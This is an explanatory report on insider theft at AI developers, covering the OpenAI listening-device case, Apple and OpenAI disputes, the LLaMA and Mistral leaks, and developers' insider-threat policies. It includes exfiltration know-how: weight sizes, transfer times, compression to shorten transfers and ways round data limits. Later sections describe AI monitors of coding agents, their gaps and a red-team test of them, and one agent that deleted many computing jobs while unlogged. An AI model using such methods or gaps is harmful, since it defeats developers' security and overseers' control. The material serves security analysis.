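OpenAI's security staff found the listening device in a conference room during a routine sweep on 30 September. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about six times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors say he also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder unattended in another room. OpenAI says its models helped the company understand the device and trace it to him.

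The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Neither has found evidence that he leaked anything. OpenAI also says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI discovered this much faster than xAI discovered Li's upload (17 days) or Google discovered Ding's (587 days). The sweep worked, though luck may have helped. How often OpenAI sweeps its rooms is not public, and if it does so monthly, it could easily have found the recorder several weeks later. It is also unclear how Alfozan got into the room on 28 September. By 5 October, OpenAI may have left the room accessible on purpose to see who came back for the device.

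### The recording charge and Alfozan's defence

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

This charge is much easier to prove than trade-secret theft. Prosecutors do not have to identify a secret, show that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect it or prove who stood to gain. Because the offence includes attempts, they could win even if the memory card is blank. The complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and the charge does not require a motive. In a later filing, prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, and argued that his conduct was criminal whatever his motive.

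The complaint does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes, but government officials have gone further in public. FBI Director Kash Patel said the aim was to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

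William Pernik, Alfozan's first lawyer, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the search and arrest had surprised his client. Pernik stressed that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under "a general federal recording statute", not with sharing trade secrets, and asked the public not to draw conclusions from his nationality. A second lawyer, David Rizk, entered a not-guilty plea on 6 November. In their reported comments, neither lawyer explained why Alfozan looked behind the television.

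### The alleged Saudi ties and the detention ruling

Prosecutors raised Alfozan's Saudi connections mainly to keep him in jail before trial. In their request, they cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom.

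He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, two weeks after the recorder was placed, and was due to travel with his wife and baby son. His wife and son left the country without him soon after his arrest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, gives both sides' accounts of their departure. Prosecutors say the Saudi government had paid for the wife's and son's original tickets, and that when the airline cancelled that flight, a member of the Saudi military allegedly booked them business-class seats to Qatar. The defence says this man is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and planned to return to support her husband.

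At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse considered a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay Alfozan's entire bond. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Tse asked. He said the offer looked like a blank cheque and ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. His concern makes sense, because a bond deters flight only if the defendant, or someone he cares about, would lose money if he fled, and a government might be willing to accept the loss.

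Tse changed his mind on 24 November and set bond at $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan must put up half of the bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

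Tse was ruling only on whether Alfozan would appear in court, not on whether he was innocent of the recording charge or whether a government had been involved. But Tse had heard the prosecutors' best arguments about Saudi Arabia, which they had every reason to make at that stage, and found that these did not show espionage.

The Saudi evidence seems thin so far. A Saudi engineer who works with a Saudi investment firm could easily know a royal who is hiring for an AI project. The consulate's offer suggests that the Saudi government wanted Alfozan out of jail, but it doesn't show that anyone there had asked him to record OpenAI's executives. To charge economic espionage, prosecutors will need to show what he intended at the time, which they failed to do with Ding. Messages between Alfozan and the royal from before 28 September would come from the relevant period, but they would prove little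 if they only discussed a job.

Prosecutors say their investigation is continuing and "may result in additional serious charges". Alfozan currently faces one count, and the trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and several former Apple employees, alleging that they took confidential information to help OpenAI's hardware business. OpenAI denies the allegation. It had moved into consumer hardware in 2025, when it bought io, a start-up co-founded by Apple's former chief designer, Jony Ive.

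In August, Apple added that it had "reason to believe" at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, Law360 reports. That number is hard to interpret because "kept or used" could describe an engineer who copied a blueprint for a new job or one who forgot about old work messages on a phone. xAI's accusations against its departing employees covered a similar range of conduct.

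The number may matter more as evidence about OpenAI itself. Apple accuses OpenAI of misappropriation as an organisation because it is trying to avoid the fate of xAI's suit, where xAI alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct. A judge could infer that OpenAI knew if a dozen people brought Apple's files to one project and their managers put them to use. It would be much harder to infer anything about the company if those people had merely failed to clear out their devices.

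OpenAI made its own accusation in a court filing on 14 October, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The accusation concerns an employee who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and then returned to Apple. OpenAI says an internal technical review found that the employee sent more than 100 highly confidential files to personal accounts on 2 June 2026, their last day. It also says the employee gave a presentation about OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives, including the vice-president of operations in Asia.

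Apple says its review found no evidence for these claims. Its lawyers found no OpenAI files in the repositories linked to the employee's work. They also say the personal phone numbers OpenAI identified do not match the one the employee used for work at Apple, and that Apple had not been told about the alleged presentation.

The two accounts could both be true. Apple searched its own systems, which helps establish whether the files reached Apple, but OpenAI's main allegation is that they reached the employee's personal accounts. Someone could also describe a product plan from memory without bringing any files to work. OpenAI should be able to tell from its logs whether the transfers happened. It would have a harder time checking the presentation, because the people who would have attended work for Apple.

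OpenAI is now in roughly the position xAI was in, and Apple could use Judge Lin's reasoning about "passive receipt". However, her ruling does not bind other judges, and the facts here are more favorable to OpenAI. Li was only a job candidate, but if the employee gave the other presentation after returning to Apple, they were on Apple's payroll, which could make Apple liable.

Both disputes appear to be about consumer devices rather than AI models. The files on OpenAI's list include images of the unreleased hardware, manufacturing data, supplier information, standards for cosmetic finishes and reports on how to coat and seal components. None of the reported allegations involve model weights, training code or AI chip designs, and Apple's suit is about OpenAI's hardware plans.

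The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its models, since a company may protect its research systems far more strictly than a folder of product drawings. Still, an employee's last day is an obvious time to watch for large transfers. If OpenAI's account is right, its controls failed to prevent the transfer of more than 100 files that day, and it is unclear whether they raised an alert.

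### Phone chips and Iran

In February 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three engineers in San Jose, California: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Both sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for a company that makes mobile processors. A grand jury indicted all three for conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice.

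The Google files concerned the security and cryptography of Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Tensor is a different chip from the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in the Ding case. The phone processor runs small AI models, but someone who stole its security design would learn nothing about how to train Gemini.

Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali moved hundreds of files to a messaging platform, into channels labelled with the defendants' first names. Google's security systems detected her activity, and Google cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit stating that she had not shared Google's confidential information with anyone outside the company, which prosecutors say was false.

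Google detected this more quickly than it detected Ding's uploads, which were already in a personal account at the time. But four months later, Google accepted a similar written assurance from Ding. It may not have known by then that Ghandali's assurance was false, if it was, so accepting Ding's is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks in hindsight.

The defendants also allegedly photographed computer screens. On the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali is said to have taken about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work screen, showing his employer's secrets. Prosecutors say a device linked to her opened the pictures while she was in Iran. Data loss prevention software can't detect a photograph of a screen, because no file leaves the work computer. The company can log that an employee opened a document, but opening documents was a normal part of Khosravi's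 job.

The secrets allegedly went to Iran, but looking at stolen pictures there is different from giving them to the Iranian government, and prosecutors did not charge any of the three with economic espionage. There seems to have been no trial yet.

### Cases at other developers

A new Nvidia employee allegedly brought code from his previous employer. Valeo, a French car-parts maker, says its engineer Mohammad Moniruzzaman copied tens of thousands of files and the source code for its parking and driving-assistance software before he joined Nvidia in 2021. The two companies were working on a project for the same carmaker. On a video call in March 2022, Moniruzzaman shared his screen with his former colleagues, and when he closed his presentation, they recognised Valeo's source code behind it. A German court convicted him in 2023 and fined him €14,400. Valeo then sued Nvidia, which says it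 had no interest in Valeo's code.

In Valeo's case against Nvidia, the code was on the computer of a man who was already working for Nvidia, a link to the new employer that xAI's case against OpenAI lacked. Valeo might never have found out if he had closed the window showing the code before the call.

In 2024, Meta sued a former vice-president, Dipinder Singh Khurana, accusing him of uploading internal documents to his personal Google Drive and Dropbox accounts before leaving for an AI cloud start-up. The case is borderline because the documents included information about Meta's data centres and suppliers but, as far as is known, no model code or chip designs.

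There seems to be no public case in which Anthropic or Microsoft accuses an insider of taking AI technology. The best-known insider case at a Chinese developer involves alleged sabotage rather than theft. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024 for 8 million yuan, alleging that he had tampered with code to disrupt its model training.

### Why have these suits multiplied?

Ten years ago the leading AI laboratories published most of their best methods, which left less to steal. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor how it had trained it, and its main competitors have become similarly guarded. Engineers who leave these companies now know more confidential information than their predecessors did.

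Engineers also change jobs often, and California employers cannot ban them from joining a rival, so a trade-secret claim is one of the few legal tools left. A claim can be useful even if it never reaches trial. xAI, for example, obtained a restraining order against Li.

Better records make it easier to sue. Nearly every accusation described here depends on logs, camera footage or a forensic search, without which the companies would have had little more than suspicion. AI should make such records easier to search, as OpenAI's account of tracing the recorder suggests, so the number of suits could rise even if employees steal no more than before.

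Some of the growth may come from rivalries between companies. OpenAI accused an employee returning to Apple three months after Apple sued OpenAI. A company that has been sued has a good reason to search its own logs for accusations it can make in response. OpenAI's accusation could still be true, but OpenAI might have handled the matter privately if the two companies had been on better terms.

The government has also become more interested in these cases. Patel called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" when he announced Alfozan's arrest.

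It is much harder to say how much theft has increased, if at all. The dozen or so prominent disputes are few compared with the thousand or more trade-secret cases that reach federal courts each year. Companies can also deal with an insider quietly, by getting the files back and letting the person go. If they sue publicly, customers and investors learn that their security failed, and the defendant's lawyers get a chance to ask how it failed.

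## Has an employee ever taken a model's weights?

No employee of a leading AI developer seems to have been publicly sued or charged for taking model weights. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no such case, though journalists may have missed a lawsuit, or a charge may still be under seal.

xAI counts Grok's weights among its trade secrets but has not accused Li of copying them. The "entire code base" he allegedly took would not normally include them, because companies usually store weights separately from the programs that train and run the model. Ding's documents were about Google's chips and supercomputers, and OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan took weights.

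The closest events are the leaks of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and of a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. RAND, a US research institute, probably had these leaks in mind when it wrote in 2024 of "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a top model had leaked irreversibly.

### Would anyone know?

An insider could have taken weights without the public, or even the developer, finding out. If the thief runs the model only on private machines, the developer sees no sign of its use, and a company that does discover a theft may not disclose it.

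The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the models on public websites. A spy would keep stolen weights secret, so the known leaks provide little evidence of how often such thefts happen.

The lack of known cases is still some evidence that no employee has taken a model's weights. A rival company that sold access to a stolen model would run a serious risk of exposure. Models trained separately would not have the same trillion weights, so comparing the files would reveal the theft. A stolen model with many users would probably have come to light by now, but one that a government kept in its own data centre might not have.

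Insiders are only one route to a model's weights. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the head of a RAND research centre, covers methods ranging from recruiting insiders to tampering with the hardware or software a developer buys. If hackers took a model, investigators might never learn whether an employee had helped them.

The cases do not show that developers guard weights well, because most of the accused were changing jobs or starting companies, and weights are of little use for that. OpenAI already had its own models when it recruited Li, and could not have safely sold Grok as its own. By contrast, an engineer who knows which training methods work is useful to a new employer from the first day.

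### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. It considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case. LLaMA came in four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

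In March someone posted a torrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, and GitHub took at least one offline.

In VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Neither VICE nor CyberScoop identified the person who posted the link. The most likely source is an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one. A Meta employee could also have done it, but there is no evidence of that, and so many outsiders had the files that the leak could have happened without an employee's help.

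US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta that June, complaining of "seemingly minimal protections" and saying the company should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and the answer would give a rough idea of the number of suspects. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta may therefore have minded the leak less than a company that sells access to its model would have.

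It is doubtful whether LLaMA's weights were a trade secret. A company can share a secret with outsiders who promise to protect it, but Meta would have had to show that its approval process and research licence were reasonable measures. In its notice to GitHub, Meta instead complained of copyright infringement or unauthorised use.

### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. On one benchmark, the model scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, and people began to guess that it was Mistral's.

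Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed a few days later that the leaked model was Mistral's. VentureBeat reports that he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The company had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

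If Mensch was right, an employee of the customer, not of Mistral, leaked the model. The customer had legitimate access to the weights, and Mistral's own insider controls could not have prevented the leak once the files had left its systems.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its file. Giving each customer a different mark would explain how Mistral traced the leak so fast, but Mensch did not say the company had done this. He did not publicly demand the model's removal, and he joked in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes Mistral as having no apparent plans to remove the model. Mistral had better models on the way by then, so it had less to lose than a developer whose newest model leaked.

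### How large are weights?

Weights are much larger than documents or code. The table gives rough sizes and how long each would take to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

| Material | Assumption | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | A trillion parameters at 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours |
| All the documents Ding took | 14,000 pages at 200 kilobytes each | 2.8 gigabytes | Under 4 minutes |
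| A large code base | A million lines at 40 bytes each | 40 megabytes | About 3 seconds |
| A training recipe | One page at 200 kilobytes | 200 kilobytes | About 0.02 seconds |

There are eight bits in a byte, so the first time comes from

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits a second = 80,000 seconds.

The sizes of Ding's files and of developers' newest models are not public, so these figures could be several times too high or too low. But the weights in this example are more than 350 times as large as his documents, so they would still be much larger even if the figures were that far off.

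A thief could spread the transfer over many months. Ding's main series of uploads lasted 346 days and, on these assumptions, averaged about 8 megabytes a day, the size of a few phone photographs. To move a terabyte over the same period, he would have had to upload 2.9 gigabytes every day, slightly more than all his documents combined, and the model would probably have been out of date by the time he finished.

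### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can use this difference by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte would take 100 days to get out, which would give the security team time to notice, but Ding's documents would take up less than a third of the first day's limit.

Such a limit is practical because nobody needs to read the weights. Engineers have to open documents and edit code, often on laptops, but they can test and even retrain a model while its weights stay on the company's servers. An employee would almost never have a good reason to transfer a large amount of weight data to a personal account, whereas Google's systems had to pick out Ding's notes from millions of ordinary transfers a day.

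The limit has to apply to individual machines or destinations, because a popular model's answers add up to a lot of outgoing data. A billion answers a day at 6 kilobytes each would come to 6 terabytes, so several copies of the model could go unnoticed in a company-wide total.

Thieves could shorten the transfer. They could compress the weights more heavily than a developer would for normal use, then spend time and computing power afterwards restoring the model's performance. Compressing the terabyte to a quarter of its size would cut the 22 hours to under six. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the whole terabyte would take 13 minutes. An administrator with permission to change the limit could also raise it. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the developer has to control who can plug a device into a server.

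Even a perfect limit would do little to protect designs and ideas, which people can photograph, record or remember. The US Department of Justice says Samaneh Ghandali took about 24 pictures of a work screen. That many pictures could hold an important part of a chip's design. But photographing a trillion parameters, with a thousand numbers on each screen, would take a billion pictures, or about 32 years at one a second.

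### What can a thief do with each?

Stolen weights would give a thief a finished model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 13 80-gigabyte chips, so perhaps 16 would be enough to run it. A criminal group could afford those chips, although it could not have paid to train the model. The thief would also need software to run the model, but much of that is free for models of a common design.

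Serving millions of customers takes far more chips. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that gives better performance for the money than anything on sale. A thief might also profit from selling to customers whom the developer would turn away. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may pay well for a model without safeguards, even if it is slow.

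A thief who stole only a model's weights could retrain the model for new tasks or use its answers to train another. But the thief would not get the data, the code or the results of failed experiments that went into making it, and would fall behind again when the developer released a better model. Anyone can also download capable models for free, so the advantage of stealing a secret model lasts only until the public ones catch up.

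Training methods stay useful for longer, because a rival that learns how to get more from the same computing power can use the method on its next model and perhaps on several after that. It still needs the chips and engineers to train a large model, so methods are most valuable to companies and governments that are already close to the leaders. Source code helps the same organisations by saving them months of engineering, though they may have to rewrite much of it for their own machines.

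Stolen chip designs would probably take years to become useful, but they could eventually make a country less dependent on foreign chips. Stealing the weights of Gemini, Google's model, would not have helped Ding with his plan to develop world-class computing infrastructure in China.

### Which theft would be more dangerous?

Weights matter more than a training recipe for the misuse that developers warn about, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. A small group could run a stolen model without its safeguards or the developer's oversight, but it could do very little with a recipe because it could not pay for the training. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, similarly describes the loss of expensive intellectual property as one harm from weight theft, but not the largest.

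Stolen methods and chip designs probably add more than stolen weights to another danger, a race in which governments or companies cut back on safety work to avoid falling behind. They could keep a rival closer to the leading developers for years, while stolen weights might do so for only a few months. Methods and chip designs would also help a careless developer build a dangerous model without safeguards.

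A government with large data centres could benefit from both. It could use stolen weights immediately in its own AI research, and a model good enough at programming and experiments might help it rediscover the methods it had failed to steal. The weights would then be worth much more to it than their short life as a product suggests.

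## What do AI companies say about insider threats, and what controls have they promised?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all say they protect their models from theft, but none promises to stop every employee from stealing them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most open about this limit. Since May 2025, its main security standard has not covered theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Google DeepMind recommends security designed for insider threats only for models that could speed up AI research. xAI has promised to stop motivated thieves without state backing, a description that would fit Li.

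These promises mostly cover model weights, but the employees are accused of taking code, chip designs and plans. Most also came too late to have affected Ding, whose main series of uploads ended in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. It groups attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level for each group. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop that group and all weaker ones.

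| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
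| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders such as disgruntled employees first appear at level 3 of RAND's security levels, alongside criminal gangs. An insider doesn't need a gang's budget, because the company already gives its employees access that a gang would have to work for. A government can also bribe or blackmail staff, or get its own recruit hired, and a company needs level 4 or 5 to withstand that. RAND thought no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

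RAND's main advice on insiders is to limit their opportunities to steal model weights. A company should keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can access them, and have employees use models through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. RAND also recommends a dedicated insider threat programme and tests in which outside experts simulate a theft.

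The levels measure only how well a company protects its model weights. Google could have kept Gemini's weights at level 3 while storing its chip documents on an intranet where any engineer with a reason to read them could also copy them.

### Which insiders does Anthropic exclude?

Anthropic's safety policy has a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights".

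Until May 2025, "most attackers" included most employees, and the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard by excluding all insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

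In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to the systems that handle model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term is misleading because the definition is based on access rather than skill. It covers a careless engineer who can request an hour on a server that runs Claude, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who can't. Li, who worked on every layer of xAI's technology, would almost certainly have counted as sophisticated at Anthropic. Ding might have as well, since he worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres.

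Anthropic has given two reasons for the exclusion. The first, given in the list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger did not justify the protection. ASL-3 addresses the weapons risk from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

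This argument works for an employee who sells one copy to a rival company, which would not want to share it, but it is weaker for one who posts the weights online. Whoever put LLaMA on 4chan gave everyone a model without safeguards in a single act, and Anthropic could not recall a leaked file the way it can fix a jailbreak. Limiting how many employees could do this makes a leak less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic could reply that an employee would gain little from publishing the weights, and the lack of any known case supports that.

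The second reason is that Anthropic cannot yet provide the protection. In the February report it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the strongest state hackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is an admission of weakness and would still apply if the danger grew.

The exclusion was still in place in August 2026. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and no longer sets out the ASL-3 standard in detail. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the existing protections, and it describes their limits in separate risk reports, most recently its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. According to a summary on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods remain out of scope, and Anthropic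 says that no developer of the most advanced models can stop them. Anthropic is much better placed to judge its own security than its competitors'.

Employees with access still face controls, even though the standard treats them as out of scope. For example, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and that rule matters most for the people the standard excludes. But Anthropic does not promise that such measures would be enough.

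### Anthropic's standard for the whole industry

Anthropic's policy also recommends a far stricter standard for all developers, but the company does not promise to meet it unilaterally. The standard would apply once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. By then, security should be roughly at RAND's level 4, and even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

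A chief executive can normally overrule the security team, so this would require a system in which, for example, no single person can release a model or switch off the logs. The recommendation covers misuse as well as theft. An insider who can use a model without safeguards inside the company can misuse it without stealing it.

Anthropic says it cannot follow the recommendation unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused, careless ones would continue without it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would have paused development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. An employee theft that Anthropic judged too hard to prevent could therefore, in principle, have been a reason to stop. Under the current policy, the company must instead describe that risk and weigh it against the benefits of continuing.

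### Would Anthropic's ten controls have stopped Ding?

Anthropic listed ten notable controls on model weights in the February report and still listed ten in August. Would the same ten have protected Google's chip documents in 2022?

Several of these controls stop outsiders who pretend to be employees. Anthropic requires physical security keys for logging in, accepts only approved company devices, makes people with special cloud privileges log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. It also separates its more and less sensitive networks, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another. None of these measures would have stopped Ding in California, where he used his own account on his own work laptop. The rule against unapproved networks might have blocked the files he uploaded from China in December 2023, unless it treated his connection to Google's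 network as approved.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and where anyone can store weights. Ding's documents were too small to trigger a transfer limit designed for files of several terabytes, and a storage rule for weights would not have covered his PDFs. Another control lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices. A company would probably allow the notes app and ordinary cloud account that Ding used to copy and upload Google's files, but the rule should have blocked the voice-changing program he downloaded in 2023.

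The two remaining controls are approval by a second person and centralised monitoring with automatic alerts. Second-person approval could have made Ding explain why he needed a TPU's internal specifications. It is practical for a handful of weight files that almost nobody needs to read, but much less so for documents that, according to Ding's lawyers, 160,000 people could open. Centralised monitoring fits Ding's case best, but Google already had extensive logs, and the difficulty was getting anyone to look at the right entries.

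In October 2024 Anthropic published a broader list of planned controls, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It called the plans non-binding but said many were already in place. They included separate clearance levels for sensitive information such as training techniques, so they were meant to protect secrets short enough to fit on a page as well as model weights. Anthropic also planned to monitor access to other valuable intellectual property, sweep its offices for listening devices, and set out fake model weights as bait. Bait helps avoid false alarms because no honest employee has a reason to copy a file that nobody uses.

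It is hard to judge how well these controls work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report and did not say which six. Anthropic has good reason not to tell thieves where the gaps are, but the redactions mean that the public list describes the controls at their best.

### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's most ambitious promise about insiders is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, sets a target date of 1 January 2027. AI agents now write code and run experiments inside the company, often with an employee's permissions, so they can do much of the harm that a dishonest employee could.

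Such a system could help with the problem Google's witnesses described, that the logs were too large for people to read. Anthropic already uses a similar system to monitor the coding agents its staff use. In February 2026, one model was checking at least a tenth of the code edits and commands of over 90 percent of employees and flagging about 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries, along with about 20 full transcripts a week.

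In a test, the first model caught 91 percent of 187 subtle, invented attacks. Anthropic did not test the second model this way, even though a filter that discards thousands of flags could easily discard the flag for a real attack. Both models were used to detect AI misbehavior rather than employees copying files, and nobody has published a comparable test for human theft.

Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring also had gaps in August. It did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive machines, and it was easy to switch off. In one incident, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging. The company learned of the incident only from the deletions and had no record to confirm its view that the agent had made a mistake. A thief who knew about such gaps could have used them to avoid leaving a record.

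METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, did the closest outside examination of Anthropic's monitoring so far. In that test, which also concerned AI agents, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A second goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to harden its systems generally by 1 July 2027. The company thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but not necessarily this one, so the hardening may come too late for the models that most need it.

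Anthropic has also been testing isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be practical within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security, mainly to measure how much this would slow its staff. It had not focused on matching physical protections, and it planned to start by running some finished models in isolation. Posner's point about Rockwell's drawings applies on a larger scale here, because the surest way to stop researchers from sending secrets out is to cut them off from tools and data they use all day.

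### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

The other three companies have published less about insiders.

| Company and date of document | Threat described | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to August 2026 | Theft of weights; misuse by insiders | Criminals, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights | Insiders with access to weights; states that target the company | Two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, monitoring |
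| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Theft of weights and removal of safeguards | Depends on the model's abilities, from RAND's level 2 to level 4 | Those above the recommended level | Security matching each RAND level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Theft of weights and other sensitive assets | No detailed list | No detailed list | Minimum necessary access, layered defences, monitoring |
| xAI, August 2025 | Theft of critical model information | Motivated thieves without state backing | States, by implication | Few details |

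Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes its security levels from RAND. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. On RAND's scale, level 3 is the lowest at which a company should expect to stop a disloyal employee, one level above the recommendation for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

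That is lower than Anthropic's standard for similar models, which covers at least some insiders. But these are recommendations for the whole field, and Google's actual security may be better. When prosecutors first charged Ding, in March 2024, a Google spokesperson said the company had "strict safeguards" against the theft of its trade secrets. The jury later found that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect at least some of the documents, which is a much lower standard than preventing the theft.

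OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a set of security controls for any model with "High" capability in areas such as biology. The April 2025 version limits people to the access they need and relies on several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything. In a December 2025 post about cybersecurity, OpenAI also said it had an insider-risk programme. The framework does not specify which insiders OpenAI thinks it could stop. Because OpenAI has not published a precise standard, outsiders cannot accuse it of lowering that standard for employees, as they can with Anthropic.

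xAI made the boldest statement. A draft of its risk management framework in February 2025 said the company intended to have security good enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. In the final version, dated 20 August 2025, xAI said that it had such security. It had found Li's upload nine days earlier.

xAI's promise covers "critical model information", which could mean only the weights, and xAI has not accused Li of taking those, so the timing may look worse than it is. But in the ordinary sense of the phrase, the code that trains and runs Grok would be a large part of that information. If xAI's allegations are true, a motivated thief with no known state backing had just succeeded in stealing such information.

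### What have executives said about spies?

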